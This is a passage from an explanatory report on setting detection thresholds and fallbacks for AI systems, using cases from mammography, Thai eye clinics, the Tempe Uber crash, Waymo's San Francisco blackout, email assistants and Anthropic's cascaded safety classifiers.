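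The effect also appears among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

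This is a problem for case A, because a low threshold fills the queue with familiar scans. Only 3% of flags are correct at a threshold of 0.54, compared with 12% at 1.7. The luggage figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If reviewers missed 30% of the unfamiliar scans in the long queue at 0.54 and 16% in the short queue at 1.7, they would find 65 a day at the lower threshold and 52 at the higher one. The prevalence effect therefore reduces the benefit of the lower threshold, but that threshold is still the better choice, at least if the effect on radiologists is of similar size and they have time for the long queue.

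In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before reporting one, much like a detector with a raised threshold. They were no worse at telling targets from clutter. Several attempts to lower their threshold failed, but a series of short retraining periods worked. During these periods, targets were common and the volunteers learned at once whether they were right. They then kept the lower threshold when targets became rare again. A hospital could copy this with short sessions of old scans whose diagnoses it knows, although the experiments took place in a laboratory and don't show how long the benefit would last on a ward.

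Human reviewers can be prone to automation bias, which means trusting a computer's answer too readily. A systematic review of 74 studies found it in healthcare and other fields, according to *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024). In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

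A reviewer of unfamiliar inputs is especially exposed to this bias, because the detector flags the cases where the model's answer deserves least trust. If the screen shows "cognitively normal" above a stroke scan, the reviewer may pass the scan for the same reason the model did. An obvious precaution is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. German breast-screening software does roughly this.

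### The eye clinics in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied nurses using Google's retinopathy software in 11 Thai clinics. The researchers visited regularly over eight months, watched eye screenings and interviewed staff.

The clinics had good reason to want the software. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed the retina and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Many nurses could tell that an eye looked abnormal, but not how severe the disease was. According to Beede and colleagues, nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and usually got the results one to two weeks later, though the article mentions waits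 of up to ten weeks. The software was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give an answer within ten minutes.

Before grading a photograph, the software checked its quality. If blur or dark areas might hide part of the retina, it labeled the image "ungradable" and gave no diagnosis. This check worked much like a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because developers had trained the grading model on high-quality images and could not be sure its answers on poor ones would be reliable.

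In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the gate rejected more than a fifth of the images. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing the picture so the gate would accept it.

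Slow connections added to the delay. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

The gate protected the grading model's accuracy, but its false alarms burdened patients. In the cost formula, e₁ included a day's travel and perhaps a day's lost wages, as well as the specialist's time. It is also doubtful whether a dim photograph from a Thai clinic should count as unfamiliar, since the clinics needed the system to handle exactly that kind of image, even though it was unlike the training images.

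The researchers responded by changing the fallback. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's records instead of automatically referring every patient. A false alarm then took some of a specialist's time instead of making a patient travel, so the same rejection rate did less harm. She says the change reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

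Letting every rejected image through would have been dangerous. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites an estimate that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. A cataract, for instance, clouds the photograph. In an Indian trial of another AI system, described in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders called 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The AI system rejected four eyes, none with a cataract. It spared patients almost all unnecessary trips but missed 92% of the images that people could not read.

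### What later eye-screening programmes changed

Google's software has since spread well beyond the first clinics. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia.

The Indian programme tries to get a gradable photograph before referring a patient. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that staff take up to three photographs of each eye. If all of them are ungradable, staff use drops to widen the pupil. Only patients who still have an ungradable eye are referred for that reason.

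Rejections were still common. Brant and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites, of which the software had classified 20.9% as ungradable. Ophthalmologists judged 13.1% of the same images ungradable. The software must therefore have rejected at least 351 gradable images, a false-alarm rate of at least 8.9%. Among patients over 60, 32.5% had an ungradable image, compared with 14.9% of younger patients.

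Brant and colleagues say that the programme set the gate to favour the grading model's accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose a different setting. A clinic with an ophthalmologist on site can tolerate more rejections than a clinic whose patients would have to travel for hours to see one.

A published accuracy figure may leave out rejected patients. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two commercial programs on 1,716 patients with undilated pupils at a German diabetes centre. One of them, IDx-DR, gave no result for 438 patients (25.5%) because of poor image quality. Among the patients it could grade, it detected 90.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy. This fell to 52.7% when everyone without a result was counted as undetected. The lower figure is right if nobody follows up the rejected patients,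 but too low if a doctor examines all of them.

The second program, RetCAD, issued image-quality warnings for 120 patients but still gave each of them a disease score. Because the score was continuous, Poschkamp and colleagues could recalculate who would need to see an ophthalmologist at different disease thresholds. At the manufacturer's threshold, the clinic would have referred 369 patients and missed 13 severe and 67 moderate cases. At a much lower threshold, it would have referred 766 and missed 2 severe and 13 moderate cases. The 397 extra referrals would have found 65 more patients with moderate or severe disease, about one in six. Poschkamp and colleagues chose the lower threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so the gain would probably be smaller in a new group.

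### Two thresholds in German breast screening

In the Thai clinics, one cut-off decided between an automatic diagnosis and a referral. PRAIM, a study of breast-cancer screening in Germany, used separate thresholds for reassuring radiologists and for alerting them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist using the AI software. The study shows what happens when an alert reaches a specialist who has time to consider it. Because the software flags suspected cancer, the study doesn't show how well anyone can detect unfamiliar mammograms.

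Two radiologists read every examination, and if either finds something suspicious, a group of doctors decides whether to call the woman back. The developers tuned one model to miss as few cancers as possible and set its threshold so that it would tag about 60% of examinations "normal". They tuned another model to raise few false alarms and set its threshold so that it would tag about 1.5% of examinations for a "safety net". The remaining examinations got neither tag.

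Radiologists saw the normal tag in their worklist before they opened an examination. The safety net stayed hidden until they had made their own assessment. If they judged an examination unsuspicious but the model had classified it as suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Model's score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
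| Alert shown, because the radiologist had seen nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Doctors called the woman back for tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, a far higher share than in most of the studies of drug warnings. Radiologists saw an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations, and each alert marked a particular place in the image. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were false, because a cancer that a radiologist dismissed may take years to become apparent. The researchers plan to check after two to three years.

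Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, after recalling 1,905 women from that group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that screening would have missed those 20 cancers if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Compared with ordinary screening, however, the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and the recall rate by 15%, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher.

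Radiologists read every examination and detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.7 in the control group, after statistical adjustment. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, so the study was not randomised. Some used it for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their old program for the others, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. More than half of the additional cancers were at an early stage that may never become dangerous, so some women may have had treatment they didn't need. Vara, the company that makes the software, employed some of the researchers.

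Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert only after the radiologist's own reading limits automation bias. This is plausible, but they did not compare it with showing the alert first. They also suggest that automation bias may be useful with the normal tag, by discouraging unnecessary recalls. The 20 cancers show that radiologists didn't always defer to the tag, but nobody can count any they may have missed by deferring to it.

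In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a mark and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. If the hospital network's radiologists could give each flagged brain scan a first look in 99 seconds, they could get through all 3,020 flags in 83 hours, the same time as 500 ten-minute reviews. The first look would have to find only two-thirds of the unfamiliar scans to do as well as a perfect review of the 500 highest-scoring scans. It would take longer than 99 seconds in practice, because an MRI scan contains many more images than a mammogram, but a network short of radiologists should test it before raising the threshold.

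### Learning when to hand over

All the thresholds so far treat the reviewer as equally good at every flagged input. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a system to predict where a person will do better than the model. The system should hand over an input *x* when

model's expected loss on x > reviewer's expected loss on x + cost of the review

Chow's rule is the special case where the right-hand side is the same for every input. To estimate the reviewer's loss, developers need past cases with the model's output, the reviewer's decision and the correct answer.

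CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a clinical example, described in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023). CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and uses records of this kind to learn which of the model's scores should send a case to clinicians. On data from a British breast-screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two clinicians, missed the same share of cancers and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

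These results come from past cases that clinicians read in their ordinary work. They don't show how the same clinicians would perform on a queue of only deferred cases, where the workload and the share of diseased patients would differ. The method also can't be trained on kinds of input absent from the records. A stroke scan on which the Alzheimer's classifier is confident could get the same score as an easy case, and CoDoC would leave it to the classifier. A hospital using such a system would still need a detector of unfamiliar inputs to send that scan to a radiologist.

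## When a flag must be resolved in seconds

A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second, so when it flags an unfamiliar input, its fallback has to work almost immediately, usually before a person can help. A flagged brain scan can wait ten minutes for a radiologist because the image won't change in that time.

The obvious fallback is to stop, but the driver behind may not react in time, and a stationary car can block an ambulance. On a road, a false alarm can therefore injure people just as a missed input can, whereas in the hospital it mainly wasted a specialist's time.

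### Alarms per hour

A detector on a vehicle scores many images a second, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce frequent alarms:

flagged frames per hour = frames per second × 3,600 × false-alarm rate

At ten frames a second and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags 36 frames an hour. If the errors are independent, that is a false alarm about every 100 seconds. The 5% rate common in research would wrongly flag 1,800 frames an hour.

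Raising the threshold until false alarms are rare enough to tolerate would make the detector almost useless. Limiting them to one in 100 hours of driving requires a rate of about 1 in 3.6 million frames. The toy detector reaches that rate at a threshold of 5, where it misses 99.9% of unfamiliar frames.

Errors on a real road are rarely independent, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If glare from a low sun causes a false flag on one frame, it will probably cause one on the next. The 36 flagged frames could be 36 separate alarms or a single alarm lasting 3.6 seconds. A team should therefore run the detector on recordings of whole drives and count separate alarms.

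### Requiring several flagged frames

A common remedy is to act only after several flagged frames in a row. If errors are independent and occur at the 0.1% rate, requiring two frames reduces false alarms from 36 an hour to one every 28 hours, and requiring three reduces them to one every 28,000 hours or so.

However, the toy detector flags only 14% of unfamiliar frames at that threshold. It would need 0.7 seconds on average to flag an unfamiliar object once, 6 seconds to flag it twice in a row and 44 seconds to flag it three times in a row. The team has to lower the threshold when it adds the rule. This table shows the result if the team allows one false alarm an hour and all errors are independent:

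| Flagged frames required in a row | False-alarm rate per frame | Average time to an alarm | Distance covered at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 4.7 s | 95 m |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5 s | 31 m |
| 3 | 3.1% | 1.1 s | 22 m |
| 5 | 12.6% | 1.0 s | 20 m |

Requiring two or three frames works much better than one, but going from three to five helps very little. Each required frame also adds a tenth of a second of delay, which changing the threshold can't reduce.

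A three-frame rule loses most of its benefit when errors are correlated. Suppose that after one false flag, the next frame has an 80% chance of another. The 36 falsely flagged frames an hour then come in about seven bursts, and the rule still raises 4.6 false alarms an hour. Misses are also correlated, because an object that looks ordinary in one frame tends to look ordinary in the next. A second type of sensor may help more than extra frames from the same camera.

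### One second of suppressed braking in Tempe

Uber built a longer delay into a test car because it feared false alarms. On 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was still in development, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report on the crash by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how the delay worked.

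The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator got no alert when that second began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

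| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began withholding braking |
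| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking as hard as the system's limits allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced that to between 30 and 35 mph. If the braking had built up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

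The system had already lost 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and recognising the emergency. Whenever its classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A rule that counts flagged frames should keep a single count for each object, even when the label changes. A model may well keep changing its label for an object it doesn't recognise, and restarting the count each time would create a similar weakness.

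A person crossing between junctions is a common input for a car in a city. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. As with the rare European traffic sign, the system had not learned to handle the input. A detector calibrated on those drives could have scored her as familiar.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The operator had been streaming a video and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB accepted that briefly withholding a manoeuvre might be technically reasonable in a system expected to make errors, but criticised the lack of other protection. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided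 the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber later removed the one-second delay in stages and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result doesn't show how many false alarms the car would have had at 45 mph.

### The San Francisco blackout

The system in Tempe acted too late on a real hazard, whereas Waymo's robotaxis caused trouble in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 by sending too many requests for help. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened many traffic lights.

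According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. This request is like a flag whose fallback is a remote operator. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. During a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but the requests spiked and a backlog formed.

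Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a later filing to the state regulator. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at intersections, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

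City supervisors held a hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account, but this seems to confuse stops with vehicles. Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in its filing, and only 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

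The remaining stops still caused serious disruption. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A supervisor contrasted that wait with the 30-second limit in a recent state law.

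Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In effect, this raises the threshold for one kind of flag in one area. The queue should get shorter, but the cars will cross more dark intersections without anyone checking their decision.

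At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic, how many remote operators the company had relative to its operating fleet, or when it would increase capacity. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had already reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. But without knowing how many agents were available that evening and how long each request took, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had too few people or managed its queue badly. Smith raises the possibility of bad queue management in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, and says he has seen companies in this industry with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which operators freed them would have mattered.

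### Staffing for the average

An invented fleet shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose 800 vehicles each make 0.5 requests an hour, and each request takes an operator two minutes:

operators busy = 800 × 0.5 × 2 / 60 ≈ 13

The company keeps 20 operators on duty at a time to allow for busy moments. If requests arrive at random, standard queueing formulas suggest that about 6% will wait, for around 18 seconds on average.

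Now a blackout raises the rate to 5 requests an hour per vehicle. If every request got an immediate answer, the fleet would make 4,000 an hour, which would occupy 133 operators. The 20 on duty can answer 600. Within about ten minutes, more than half of the fleet is standing still. If the blackout continues, the queue settles at around 680 vehicles, each waiting 68 minutes for an answer.

Chance alone would almost never produce such a surge. If the vehicles' requests were independent, a fleet averaging 400 an hour would usually make between 360 and 440. During the blackout they are not independent, because the same event triggers requests from every vehicle at the same time. A few more operators would make little difference, and keeping 133 on duty every day would leave nearly all of them idle.

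The same event can also cut vehicles off from their operators. The San Francisco outage disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith notes that a complete loss of wireless communication would have left the cars with no remote help. An earthquake could do this on a larger scale.

A company can test its threshold on events that affect many vehicles at once, as well as on average days. It can replay recordings from a blackout, a flood or a street festival through the detector and count the flags per hour across the fleet. It also needs a plan for when there are more requests than its operators can handle. Operators could give one answer that applies to every vehicle at the same intersection, and the company could stop accepting new trips while most of its cars are still moving. In the invented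 fleet, the company would have only a few minutes to decide.

### Choosing a fallback for a moving machine

Hodge and colleagues' safety review recommends deciding before deployment how the system will respond to an alert, including its immediate action. For a vehicle, the main options differ in how long they take and what they require:

| Fallback | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The evidence is weak and the possible hazard is some distance ahead | May not be enough if the hazard is close |
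| Stop in the lane | A collision is likely | Traffic behind may hit the vehicle, and it blocks the road |
| Pull over | Doubt persists and there is time to find a space | Relies on the perception system that the flag has called into question |
| Ask a remote operator | The vehicle can wait safely | Fails when the queue is long or the connection is lost |
| Continue under stricter limits | A known condition affects a whole area | The limits may not suit the actual hazard |

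Slowing down is often the best first response because it leaves time to gather more evidence. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 29 metres to stop from 45 mph but only 9 metres from 25 mph. If there turns out to be no hazard, the passengers have lost a few seconds.

A single threshold can't take advantage of this difference. Suppose an unnecessary stop does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary slowdown, and a justified stop prevents twice as much harm as a justified slowdown. Compared with slowing down, stopping then does 99 more units of harm when it is unnecessary and prevents one more unit when it is justified. The toy detector's threshold for stopping should therefore be ½ ln 99, or about 2.3, above its threshold for slowing down.

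The risk of stopping depends on where the vehicle is. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed unnecessary braking, but with that many rear-end collisions, a developer would worry about it. In the San Francisco blackout, stopping put people waiting for an ambulance or a fire engine at risk.

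A "minimal risk condition" is the reasonably safe state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue. Smith has been campaigning for a minimum standard for that state. He says a system that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not should arguably be put in a lower category of automation. Under a standard like this, a robotaxi waiting for a remote answer would have to keep moving safely or get out of the way.

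Remote operators are too slow for an emergency like the one in Tempe. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 45 mph, a car travels 6 to 10 metres during the round trip, even if the operator needs no time to think. Waymo's operators also only answer questions rather than drive the car, and the car can reject their advice. This works for a stationary car facing an unusual obstacle, as long as an operator is free to answer.

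Stricter limits, such as a lower top speed or a smaller service area, reduce the number of decisions that must be made in seconds. Flooding shows that these limits can be hard to choose. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and issued a software update. Another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, heavy rain left Waymo cars stuck at flooded streets in San Francisco, where they blocked traffic until the company paused its service. The article doesn't establish whether the update made the cars more hesitant. Until the cars can judge water depth, suspending service early may be safer than having them stop at every puddle or drive through all of them.

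## When a flag interrupts someone using an interactive feature

Pausing a search engine, writing aid or chat assistant rarely puts anyone in danger, as stopping a car can. But each false alarm reaches the user immediately, as a refusal, a question or a missing suggestion, because no reviewer or remote operator checks the flag first. Popular features also produce many false alarms. A writing aid that checks 10 million ordinary sentences a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% interrupts its users 10,000 times a day.

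Misses often do little harm because the user is looking at the result. Someone who searches in a dialect that the engine handles badly sees irrelevant results and rewords the search. Someone who gets a clumsy suggestion from a writing aid ignores it. When false alarms do a lot of harm and misses do little, the threshold should be high, as in case B, the dog-breed app.

### When the user can't catch the mistake

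People often ask a chat assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice if the reply is wrong. A traveller who translates a message into a language they can't read has the same problem. If *v* is the share of wrong answers that users notice, *k* the cost of correcting one and *K* the cost of acting on one that nobody noticed, then:

average cost of a miss = v × k + (1 − v) × K

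Suppose a wrong answer costs $0.10 (*k*) if the user notices it and $5 (*K*) if they don't. If users notice 95% of wrong answers, a miss costs about $0.35 on average. If they notice only 20%, it costs $4.02. A flag that prevents this loss is nearly 12 times as valuable in the second case, so the toy detector's threshold should fall by about 1.2.

The cost *K* also depends on what the answer is for. One person may use a chat assistant to write a birthday poem, and another to work out a child's dose of medicine. A single threshold for the whole product would flag too many requests for poems or too few questions about doses. If the product can recognise the topic, it can use a lower threshold for medical questions and perhaps send flagged ones to a person, as the hospital does.

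### Act, ask or do nothing

So far, this report has mostly considered whether to flag an input or let it through. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out when software should ask the user instead. His test system, LookOut, read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then prepare the appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

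Call that probability *g*. Each option has one value (*u*) if the user wants the appointment and another if not, and its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by probability:

act: g × u(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(act, unwanted)

ask: g × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(ask, unwanted)

do nothing: g × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(nothing, unwanted)

On a graph with *g* on the horizontal axis, these are three straight lines, and the best option is whichever line is highest. Acting is usually best if the user wants the appointment and worst if not. Doing nothing is the reverse, and asking falls between them in both cases. If the line for asking passes above the point where the other two cross, asking is the best option over a range in the middle. The two ends of that range are the thresholds, and setting neighbouring lines equal gives their positions:

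ask instead of doing nothing when g / (1 − g) > [u(nothing, unwanted) − u(ask, unwanted)] / [u(ask, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted)]

act instead of asking when g / (1 − g) > [u(ask, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] / [u(act, wanted) − u(ask, wanted)]

In an invented example, creating a wanted appointment saves the user 30 seconds, removing an unwanted one takes 60 seconds, and answering a question takes 5.

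| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +30 | −60 |
| Ask | +25 | −5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant can't ask, it should act whenever *g* is above 67%. If it can, it should do nothing below 17%, ask between 17% and 92%, and act above 92%. At 60%, for example, acting would waste 6 seconds on average, while asking would save 13 seconds.

The longer the question takes to answer, the narrower the middle range. If answering took 15 seconds, the assistant should ask only between 50% and 75%. At 20 seconds the range disappears, and the single threshold of 67% applies again.

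The same figures can set the thresholds for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the assistant is always right about familiar emails and always wrong about unfamiliar ones, and that 1% of emails are unfamiliar. If the assistant can't ask, it should withhold help when the probability that an email is unfamiliar exceeds 33%. For the toy detector, that means a threshold of 2.95, with a false-alarm rate of 0.16% and a miss rate of 83%. If the assistant can ask, it should start doing so at a probability of 8%, which lowers the threshold to 2.10. The false-alarm rate rises to 1.8%, but the miss rate falls to 54%. The assistant should withhold help without asking only when the score exceeds 4.10, which happens for about one familiar email in 50,000.

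These thresholds assume that the user always answers and knows the right answer. When people ignored LookOut, its animated character eventually made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut could also offer less when its confidence was low. For example, if it couldn't identify a day for the meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week.

Horvitz also argued that the thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted appointment window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should rise. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold should fall. He found that people reading longer messages wanted LookOut to wait longer before offering help, so the system delayed its offers for those messages. Users could also set both thresholds themselves.

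### Users who preferred false alarms

Twenty years later, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested a similar assistant with people recruited online. It highlighted sentences in emails that seemed to request a meeting, and users could click a highlight for a shortcut to a calendar entry. A false alarm here is a highlight on a sentence that didn't request a meeting.

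Each participant handled 20 emails with one of two versions. Both were right on exactly half of the emails, an accuracy the researchers chose because it would disappoint most people. The results cover the 325 of 400 participants who passed the study's attention checks.

| | Version with more false alarms | Version with more misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct highlights | 5 | 5 |
| Emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
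| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Users' average estimate of its accuracy | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance, from 1 to 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Acceptance was higher for the version with more false alarms. The researchers had predicted the opposite, which they describe as the common view among practitioners. They measured acceptance by combining five answers, including whether people would use the assistant, recommend it or find it annoying.

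Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much effort it takes to recover from each error. A user can glance at a wrong highlight and move on, but after a missed request they have to find the meeting in the text and enter its date and time by hand. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately. The counts in the table also imply that participants using the version with more misses had meeting requests in 13 of their 20 emails, compared with seven in the other version. Having more meetings to arrange may also have lowered their ratings.

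An interactive feature may not need a low false-alarm rate if its false alarms don't interrupt the user. In this study, a false alarm took only a glance, while a miss left the user without the help they had come for. A small "check this" mark beside a chat assistant's answer might work like the highlight, but a refusal wouldn't, because the user can't ignore it and carry on. The design of the fallback changes e₁, the cost of flagging a familiar input in the cost formula, so a team needs to know what the user will see before it chooses a false-alarm rate.

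Participants spent an average of five and a half minutes on emails that were not their own, so the study can't show whether eight false highlights in every 20 emails would annoy someone after a month. The researchers say their advice applies to assistants that leave the final decision to the user and whose errors are easy to ignore. They say that in cancer screening, the severity of each error matters more than the effort of correcting it.

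The researchers also tried three ways of preparing people for the assistant's mistakes. One stated its accuracy, another explained its decisions with examples, and the third gave users a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. Preparation raised acceptance only for the version with more misses, from 4.56 to 5.23. With that version, acceptance fell over the session by 0.8 points among people who had no preparation and by 0.2 among those who had the slider, though these groups had only 23 and 18 members. The researchers had already assigned each person a version at random, so the slider's benefit seems to have come from a sense of control or more realistic expectations rather than a better threshold.

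### A second check instead of a refusal

A flag doesn't have to reach the user if another automated check can resolve it first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chat assistants, uses this approach in classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers detect harmful content, so an unfamiliar but harmless question would not trigger them. Setting their thresholds still involves the same trade-off, because refusing a harmless request is a false alarm.

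*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage cascade. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to values that the chat model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no extra computation, so it can screen every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, the system runs a separate, more compute-intensive classifier on the exchange and combines both scores to decide whether to refuse.

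The researchers ran the cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system's final refusal rate was 0.05%. If the probe's flags had led directly to refusals, users would have seen about 110 times as many. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that more false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

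The toy detector can catch many more unfamiliar inputs if flagged inputs go to a second check instead of being refused. If every flag meant a refusal and the product could refuse only 0.05% of familiar inputs, the detector would miss 90% of unfamiliar ones. If the product could send 5.5% of familiar inputs to a second check, the detector would miss 34% of unfamiliar ones, plus any that the second check overlooked. The first threshold has to be low because the second check receives only flagged inputs, so it can correct the detector's false alarms but not its misses.

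For comparison, Anthropic's earlier system had a reported refusal rate of 0.38%. The second check doesn't explain the whole improvement, because in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of several systems, their version of the earlier one refused only 0.073% of traffic. A single large classifier that examined every exchange refused 0.038%, slightly less than the final cascade. The cascade's clearest advantage over that classifier was that it needed about one-fortieth of the computing power.

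The 0.05% also includes any requests that were rightly refused. Almost all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, but it may be lower.

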